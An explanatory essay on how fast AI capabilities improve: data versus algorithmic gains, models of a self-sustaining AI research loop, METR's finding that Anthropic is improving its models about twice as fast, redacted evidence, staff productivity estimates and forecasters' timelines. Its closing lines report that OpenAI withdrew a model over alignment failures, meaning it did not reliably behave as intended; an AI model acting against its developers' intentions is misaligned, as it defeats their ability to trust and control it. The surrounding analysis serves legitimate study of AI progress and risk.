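Much of what is called "algorithmic progress" consists of better training data. Millidge (2025) argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* before anyone had tested it directly. Patel and Han then combined a published training method from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public text collection from each year, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In their largest runs, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer methods by a factor of 3.7.

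Patel and Han warn that data selection may matter less for large models. A small model can store little, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, but a large one needs so much text that strict selection would leave too little. Most of the datasets were selected from the same web crawl, so part of the gain from better data can't be repeated. The newer methods may have helped most by preventing large training runs from failing, which doesn't count as saved compute.

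Similarly, the nanochat project matches GPT-2 seven years later at about one 600th of the training cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* suggests that this could break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from using the hardware more efficiently and 8 from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, these rough guesses multiply to a factor of 100, or slightly less than a factor of two a year.

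Training data can also make algorithms look better than they are. When a large model generates training text for a smaller one, researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute, so the large model's contribution looks like a gain in efficiency.

Reinforcement learning causes a similar problem, because developers publish little about the compute they use for it. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress came from training done after pretraining. Someone who counted only pretraining compute would attribute all of that progress to better algorithms, even though OpenAI was using far more compute for reinforcement learning.

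Suppose a developer uses 10 units of compute to pretrain a model and 1 unit for reinforcement learning. Its next model uses 10 units for each, and the old method would have needed 100 units of pretraining and 10 of reinforcement learning to perform as well. Efficiency has improved tenfold if we count only pretraining, but 5.5-fold if we count all compute, since the new method needs 20 units instead of 110.

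Measures based on text prediction, by contrast, understate progress because they miss most of what reinforcement learning adds. For example, early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth as much pretraining to reach the same performance, although much of that may have been a one-off gain.

Developers now pay for many reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with a way to score the result. New environments can improve a model without a larger pretraining run, but training in them still takes compute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concluded that a lack of data would slow rapid progress but probably not stop it.

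### Why steady gains don't rule out a plateau

These estimates don't show whether developers are running out of better algorithms or still finding new ideas at the old rate. As long as compute keeps growing, a few old inventions that work better at larger scale can produce the same steady gains as a constant stream of new ones.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each fragment of text. As successive models of this kind get larger, their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but they remain about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. A chart based on the LSTM comparison would keep rising even if nobody improved on current models.

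The difference would show only when compute growth slowed. If compute stopped growing altogether, a four-month doubling time might lengthen to between 6 and 13 months with a steady supply of new ideas, but it could lengthen to years if the gains depended mostly on scale. Forecasters therefore can't tell from past rates of algorithmic progress whether a shortage of compute would cause a moderate slowdown or a near standstill. Ho proposes repeating the experiments with much more compute and including better data and later training. Gundlach's team had too little compute for that, but the large AI companies could do it.

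## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI is probably speeding up its own development at Anthropic. METR estimates that the company's models have improved almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because its researchers use AI. But outsiders can't check the best evidence, and neither the public ECI nor METR's time horizons show a doubling of the pace. A one-time speed-up would shorten the doubling time once, and only a self-sustaining feedback loop would keep shortening it.

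### When the loop sustains itself

Better AI speeds up the research that produces even better AI. Progress won't necessarily keep accelerating, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first and need more work for each later one.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, examines an extreme case in which AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. All progress then comes from software, which here includes algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the work done so far) doubles. Progress accelerates if r is greater than one.

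Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the work gets done twice as fast. But the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next ones take this many months:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
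|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 |

When r is 0.5, the loop fades even though AI does all the work. When r is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months, so something outside the formula would have to stop the process.

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. They estimated that software efficiency doubled about every six months, a compromise between roughly eight months for training language models and four for running them. For illustration, if the number of researchers had doubled every year, r would be 2. Forethought concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1.

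This estimate may be too high, because researchers also had more computing power every year. If some of the progress came from larger experiments, or from old ideas that work better at scale, the researchers' own work achieved less than the comparison suggests. AI systems running on a fixed number of chips would not benefit from growing computing power.

A shortage of compute for experiments can keep the loop from accelerating progress even when r is above one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests that research speed is roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, according to Kwa (2026). With compute fixed, doubling the labour then makes research only 1.46 times as fast, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates only if r is above about 1.8. If the first doubling takes 6 months and r is 1.5, the next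 three take 6.5, 7.1 and 7.6 months, so progress slows down. If r is 2, they take 5.8, 5.6 and 5.4 months, a very slight acceleration. These figures are optimistic, because Greenblatt's formula is for researchers who work faster, and extra researchers working in parallel usually help less.

Eth and Davidson treat the compute needed for experiments and the months needed to train each new model as major obstacles. They think AI researchers could plausibly overcome both, since better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments and training runs need. If each doubling of efficiency also doubled the number of useful experiments on the same chips, the condition would again be that r is greater than one. But many of the biggest past advances had to be tested at large scale, so the compute needed per experiment probably wouldn't fall that quickly.

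Holding the number of chips fixed understates the strength of the loop, because developers keep buying more. But people still choose the problems and check the results today, so assuming that AI does all the research overstates it. Cunningham and colleagues argued in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. Measurements from 2026 can show how much AI speeds up research, but they provide little evidence about r.

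### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the scores of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI for free for the work.

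METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, according to METR's report as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum comment on METR's chart, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. That implies about 15 points a year before October 2025, close to the pace of record scores on the public ECI.

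Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analysing the data. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration never happened. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its competitors' scores a misleading comparison.

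Based on all its evidence, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The team disagreed, though most of those who worked on the project settled on about two times. They had not expected much acceleration, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute.

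METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by scaling training compute faster than before. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, but stresses that this is very uncertain. If the 80% refers to the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and AI's contribution has grown since.

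Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly assists them. Fully autonomous contributions are still small, although METR saw signs that they will soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

METR also lists reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. AECI mostly measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in broader abilities. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But some growth rates have increased further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical impact.

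### The evidence Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi. Anthropic was allowed to remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that it had relied on this evidence but could not describe much of it.

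The missing evidence might not have settled the question, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them. But without it, readers can't tell whether they would have estimated 1.3, 2 or 3. METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should for a question this important.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. On 5 November, he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

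METR had already found a difference between what Anthropic knew and what it told the public. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put the factor below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

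The exact factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy. It looked to her as if Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

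### Catching up, spending more and one large model

Naam agrees that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but says much of the acceleration came from catching up with competitors. Public scores support this. On the ECI, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 in November 2025, about four points below the trend for record scores, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, half a point above the trend. Anthropic gained 12.5 points in six and a half months, or 23 points a year, while the trend rose by 14 points a year, and almost all of Anthropic's extra gain came from closing its gap with the trend.

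Anthropic may have caught up because its researchers used AI more effectively. But a company that is behind can also catch up by copying ideas its competitors have already tested, and it loses that advantage once it reaches the frontier.

The case for a speed-up beyond catching up therefore depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), data from such models raised the estimate from 1.7, in the technical report Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 (its system card), to METR's 1.9.

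The forecaster Peter Wildeford argues that the acceleration shows only if one counts such internal models. He is probably right that public charts lag behind the models companies have internally. But other developers have unreleased models too, and nobody has charted those alongside Anthropic's. Comparing Anthropic's internal models with the public trend could therefore make Anthropic look further ahead than it is.

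A single large improvement, such as the unusually big Claude Mythos Preview, could also look like faster growth. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos does not explain the data on its own, but a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace fits quite well. If that is right, about two thirds of the extra growth in METR's estimate would last, and the rest would come from the one-time jump.

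Another explanation is faster growth in spending and other inputs. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that this appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. Their finding is compatible with METR's, which concerns only the compute used for training. Anthropic could have kept expanding its training runs at the old rate while increasing its spending on experiments, staff and data faster.

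The two explanations also overlap. When Anthropic runs ten times as many AI agents for its researchers, an economist records more spending and METR records more use of AI, and both are correct. But if the gains come from having more agents, they last only as long as Anthropic can keep buying more computing power, whereas if they come from better agents, each new model could speed up work on the next without a larger budget.

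### Why staff can be 12 times as productive without 12 times the progress

Anthropic employees who use the company's best internal model say, on average, that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that is twice the figure they gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. These estimates come from informal Slack polls, and METR considers them very weak evidence.

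In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey. It thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. People are also bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

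AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date. METR started a new trial in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that its results are unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. Many participants ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure how long each task took.

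Even accurate reports of how much faster people work with AI would overstate the gain in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of 20. The researcher worked 20 times as fast, but might not have made the chart at all without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question.

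Those answers may also be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

Uplift, meaning how many times as much a researcher gets done with AI as without it, should therefore be well below 12. Kwa estimated it from how much code Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

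Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up only that half. In the simplest economic model, research output is

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

where C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work such as planning and discussing experiments, and β is the share of time that went into coding. If β is one half, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work raises output by √8, or about 2.8 times.

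The result hardly depends on how well code can replace other work, which economists measure with a number called the elasticity of substitution. At a low elasticity, researchers need both in roughly fixed proportions. At a high one, they can do much more of one and less of the other. For each elasticity, Kwa calculated how much AI must have sped up coding to explain the eightfold increase:

| Elasticity | Speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
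|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift from AI is similar whether or not code can replace other work. If it can't, AI must have made coding extremely fast for researchers to produce eight times as much code, and they spend the time they save on everything else. A much smaller speed-up is enough if code can replace other work, because researchers then spend nearly all their time coding.

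Most of the uncertainty comes from the code. AI may write more lines than a person would for the same function, and METR's early trial gives a rough figure of 1.83 times as many. If that figure is right and AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to about two. Researchers may also produce programs that barely help their research. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. He presents it as his own opinion, some of his colleagues disagree with it, and only Claude has checked the calculations.

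A company's progress speeds up less than its researchers' productivity. Researchers who think and code faster still have to wait for experiments, and the available chips limit how many they can run. By Greenblatt's formula, making researchers 2.83 times as productive with the same compute makes progress 1.77 times as fast. Even a genuine 12-fold increase in productivity would make progress less than four times as fast.

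The formula also gives the uplift needed to produce a given speedup. METR estimates that progress is 1.9 times as fast, which would require an uplift of about 3.2 if AI were the only cause. If AI produced 80% of the extra speed, an uplift of 2.7 would be enough, which is close to Kwa's estimate. This agreement makes METR's figure only slightly more believable, because the formula's exponents are rough guesses.

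The calculation also shows why people doubted earlier claims by Anthropic's staff, who reported in spring 2026 that AI had made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI helped Anthropic as much as making all its technical staff work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely.

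### Giving agents and people the same budget

METR's "expenditure horizon" more directly tests whether AI could keep the loop going without people. It compares agents and people on equal budgets, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity. The goal of the contest METR used is to speed up the training of a language model, which is a small example of the research that a self-sustaining loop requires.

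Agents kept up with people only on small budgets. They found some cheap improvements but gained less than people did from additional money. A feedback loop without people would require agents that keep finding improvements after the easy ones are gone.

The test is consistent with METR's findings at Anthropic, where AI mostly assists researchers. An agent that can't run a research project may still save a researcher many hours of coding. The test also used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are older than the internal models behind METR's latest estimate. The contest was public, so people had probably already found many of the easiest improvements, which would make further progress harder than in new research.

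### What a faster pace would do to the doubling time

The capability doubling time was about four months during most of the period METR uses as its baseline. If the time horizon accelerated as much as AECI, the doubling time would shrink in proportion. The last column of this table starts from Claude Opus 4.5, with its horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and projects the horizon of the best model in September 2026:

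| Pace compared with before | Where the figure comes from | Doubling time | Horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | METR's lowest estimate | 3.6 months | 31 hours |
| 1.4 times | Models from all developers | 2.9 months | 51 hours |
| 1.9 times | METR's main estimate | 2.1 months | 113 hours |
| 2.8 times | Top of the 95% interval | 1.4 months | 483 hours |

GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of roughly 40 hours lies between the first two rows. The true horizon would have to be almost three times as long for the main estimate to describe the public frontier. METR's measurements are imprecise enough to allow that, but they give no reason to assume it. The 3.6-month doubling time on TH2 also fits the lowest estimate best, although a trend fitted to several years of models would reflect a recent acceleration only slowly.

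GPT-6 Astra is an OpenAI model, so its horizon doesn't refute an estimate for Anthropic. OpenAI's agents have become much more successful at research tasks since March, but that doesn't show how much faster OpenAI now improves its models. METR has not published a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google. If only Anthropic has sped up, the frontier as a whole won't speed up until Anthropic is clearly ahead or its competitors benefit from AI as much as it does.

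Anthropic's next releases will provide a test that doesn't depend on redacted evidence. If AECI and ECI points are comparable, six months of progress at 29 points a year would put its models more than seven points above a frontier that rises 14 points a year. Since September 2024, no record score on the ECI has been more than 2.2 points from the trend.

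## What doubling times do forecasters assume, and how have they fared?

Forecasters who start from METR's time horizon mostly assume that it doubles every four to six months. Their dates still differ widely because they disagree about whether each doubling will be easier than the last and how long a horizon AI needs before it can take over a job. Forecasts that assumed a doubling time above five months have turned out too slow for 2026, while AI 2027, the best-known fast forecast, predicted faster progress than has occurred.

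### A superhuman coder in 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a scenario in which a company develops a superhuman coder in 2027. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the model behind the 2027 date.

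Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. They then estimated how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland chose ten years, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland's figure is so long because it refers to METR's tasks and the people METR timed. For real work, timed with the best people, the requirement was only six months.

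They also allowed for the doubling time to change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it stays constant, 45% that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each takes 10% more. Jurkovic gave these cases 50%, 40% and 10%.

If each doubling takes 10% less time, successive doublings take 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 and 3.28 months, and so on. Ten doublings take about 29 months, 20 take 40 and 40 take 44. The total never exceeds

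4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so the horizon passes every length, however long, before then.

Growing from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's requirement takes about 10 doublings, and growing to Lifland's takes about 16. Counting from March 2025, with a working year of 2,000 hours, gives these dates:

| Each doubling takes | A month and a half | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more time | February 2031 | March 2039 |
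| The same time | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| 10% less time | August 2027 | April 2028 |

Lifland requires a much longer horizon, which adds eight years to the forecast if doublings get slower but only eight months if they get faster. The required horizon therefore matters little to someone who expects faster doublings.

The table leaves out the time needed to make the system cheaper and faster, and the help that AI gives researchers along the way. With both included, the model gave a median of 2027 for both forecasters. Their overall forecasts, which allowed for factors outside the model, were 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

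### titotal's objections

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* quotes the main objections. titotal argued that a model should have a strong theoretical basis or a good record against existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and thought this one had neither. titotal also objected that many different curves fit the past horizons, that the model fitted badly when run backwards, and that it gave too much weight to doubling times that keep getting shorter.

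The AI Futures Project blamed the bad backward fit mostly on a bug in how the code increased AI's help with research over time. If AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast today and 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder exists, the speed-up at the halfway point should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the median by nine months. All the corrections together, including some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the project's own, moved Lifland's median in this model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

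Lifland defended using such a model to make decisions, replying that people can't avoid choices that depend on when AI arrives, such as whether to start law school, and that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. That is a good reason to publish a model, but not to trust its median. The project also agreed that many curves fit the data, which may be titotal's most serious point because the choice of curve alone can move the date by years.

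### Why doublings might get shorter

The AI Futures Project continued to defend shorter doublings, and later decided that 45% had been too low. It argues that AI far more capable than people could complete any task people can, so its horizon would be infinite. Equal doublings would never reach an infinite horizon, so if developers can build such AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the doublings must get shorter at some point.

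The argument works only if a task's length means the time people need for it. Someone who measures length in steps can always imagine a task too hard for a given AI. Even on the project's definition, the argument doesn't show when doubling times start to shorten. They could stay at four months until the horizon is several years long.

Cotra gives a more concrete reason in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). People can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among several workers, but they routinely divide a project that takes months. If most long projects consist of tasks that take a few weeks, AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents acting as managers. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

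METR's data don't yet settle whether doubling times keep getting shorter. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the faster trend since 2024 as evidence that they do, but a single speed-up in 2024 explains the trend at least as well.

### Similar doubling times, different dates

The project replaced its model in December 2025. The new one forecasts the arrival of an automated coder, AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it assumes less help from AI before that point.

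One of the new model's 33 parameters, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model because changing this parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper's own model has eight parameters, and its forecast does not imply a doubling time for the horizon.

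By April 2026, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo also lowered, from three years to one, the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder needs. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

A rough calculation shows how much these medians depend on doubling times getting shorter. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes in November 2025. If the horizon doubled every 5.5 months from then on, it would reach three working years in early 2032, and if it doubled every 4 months, it would reach one working year in late 2029. Both dates are well after Kokotajlo's medians. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would reach three working years in May 2029 in the first case and one working year in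 spring 2028 in the second, close to his forecasts.

### Forecasting without the horizon

By August 2026, the forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted to rely less on time horizons. They write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

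An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift, U the uplift at which AI can replace the programmers and d the doubling time of the uplift minus 1, the wait is

t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder and a doubling time of five months. Reaching an automated coder would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.2, the upper end of what METR measured in its recent trial, the same formula would give May 2029. A better estimate of the uplift for an automated coder therefore helps only if forecasters can also measure today's uplift, which has proved difficult.

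The researchers also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

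Their overall forecasts for an automated coder still differed widely:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic changed these forecasts within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had previously been around 2030, according to a quote from him in Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

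The researchers infer from METR's report that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
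| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the main model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The main model gives a later date if its runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly. None of the methods includes a doubling time for the horizon, but progress 1.7 times as fast would shorten a four-month doubling time to about 2.4 months.

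In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are changing their forecasts too quickly. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but it did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. A company has good reason to let its researchers run more experiments when they become more productive. Tadepalli calculates that twice the expected compute for experiments would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

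He also doubts the uplift that Anthropic's staff report. In his earlier explanation of METR's result, he had assumed that AI makes researchers seven times as fast. If that were true, then by Greenblatt's formula for research speed, Anthropic should rather lose 91% of its compute for experiments than lose its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. By the same formula, this corresponds to an uplift of only about 1.3.

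The comparison probably understates how useful AI is, because GPT-5.2 was already a capable assistant and the question didn't ask about working without AI. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is higher than 1.3 but thinks it is well below 7. His argument weakens the case for a sudden explosion in 2027 more than it weakens the case for some acceleration.

The November update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Tadepalli's objection is stronger against this forecast, because METR studied only AI research and its report provides no evidence about how quickly AI could learn fields where data are hard to collect. Zvi, who also expects fast progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

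### Too slow or too fast?

Forecasts stated as horizons are easiest to check. The doubling times below are partly derived. Cotra's are measured from the newest model available when she made each forecast, and the April row starts from Claude Opus 4.6. The second row starts from GPT-5's horizon of about three and a half hours on TH1.1, while the first row gives the same model's shorter horizon on TH1:

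| Forecast | Doubling time | 50% horizon | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, fast case for 2025 | 2 months | 8 hours by August 2025 | a little over 2 hours (TH1) |
| Redwood Research, August 2025 | 5.6 months | 18 hours by September 2026 (from 3½ hours on TH1.1) | about 40 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 5.8 months | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | about 40 hours in September |
| Cotra, March 2026 | 3.5 months or less | over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | still open |
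| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2026 | 4 to 4.5 months | 35 to 40 hours by September 2026 | about 40 hours |

Redwood Research had seen reasonably compelling arguments for the possibility in the first row, but it was not their central forecast. After progress in 2025 was slower than that, they expected a more ordinary pace, and progress then was faster than they expected. Cotra had put only a 20% chance on a horizon above 40 hours by the end of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached about 40 hours in September. Her later guess of more than 100 hours may be too high, because a four-month doubling time would bring the horizon from 40 hours in September to about 80 by the end of the year.

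The close match in the last row is partly luck, because METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was very imprecise and the 40 hours come from a different task set. The table is stronger evidence against the slower forecasts than for a doubling time of exactly four months.

Greenblatt underestimated progress in two other ways. He expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. He also expected horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the ratio at around 20. It estimates that horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, a much smaller gap than Naam finds.

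AI 2027 made many predictions besides task length, and its record is mixed. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found reality only about a month behind the scenario in September 2025. The AI Futures Project later put actual progress at 65% of the predicted pace, but the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centers. The project estimated that AI's boost to research was only 17% of what it had predicted. Revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later exceeded it.

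By August 2026 the project estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Some events in the scenario, such as the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, had not happened at all.

The November update then put AI's contribution to progress, or uplift, five months ahead of the scenario. Uplift had been the measure furthest behind the scenario, so either it rose extraordinarily fast or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong. Forecasters who rely on uplift instead of time horizons are therefore still using an uncertain measurement.

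AI 2027 clearly overestimated how fast the length of tasks AI can complete would grow. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the AI 2027 chart had AI completing tasks that take people months by November 2026. Even two months of work is more than eight times GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon, a difference of three doublings. For real research tasks, Naam finds that the scenario overstates the length AI can handle by a factor of more than 100, or almost seven doublings.

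### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Most of these forecasts are conditional. The 2025 model assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown, and since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has explicitly forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, it applied this condition inconsistently. If companies deliberately hold back, a late milestone would not show that the forecast was wrong about the technology.

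Companies have already begun to hold models back. Zvi reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI withdrew what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, meaning that the model did not reliably behave as its developers intended. He also reports that OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2, by late November.

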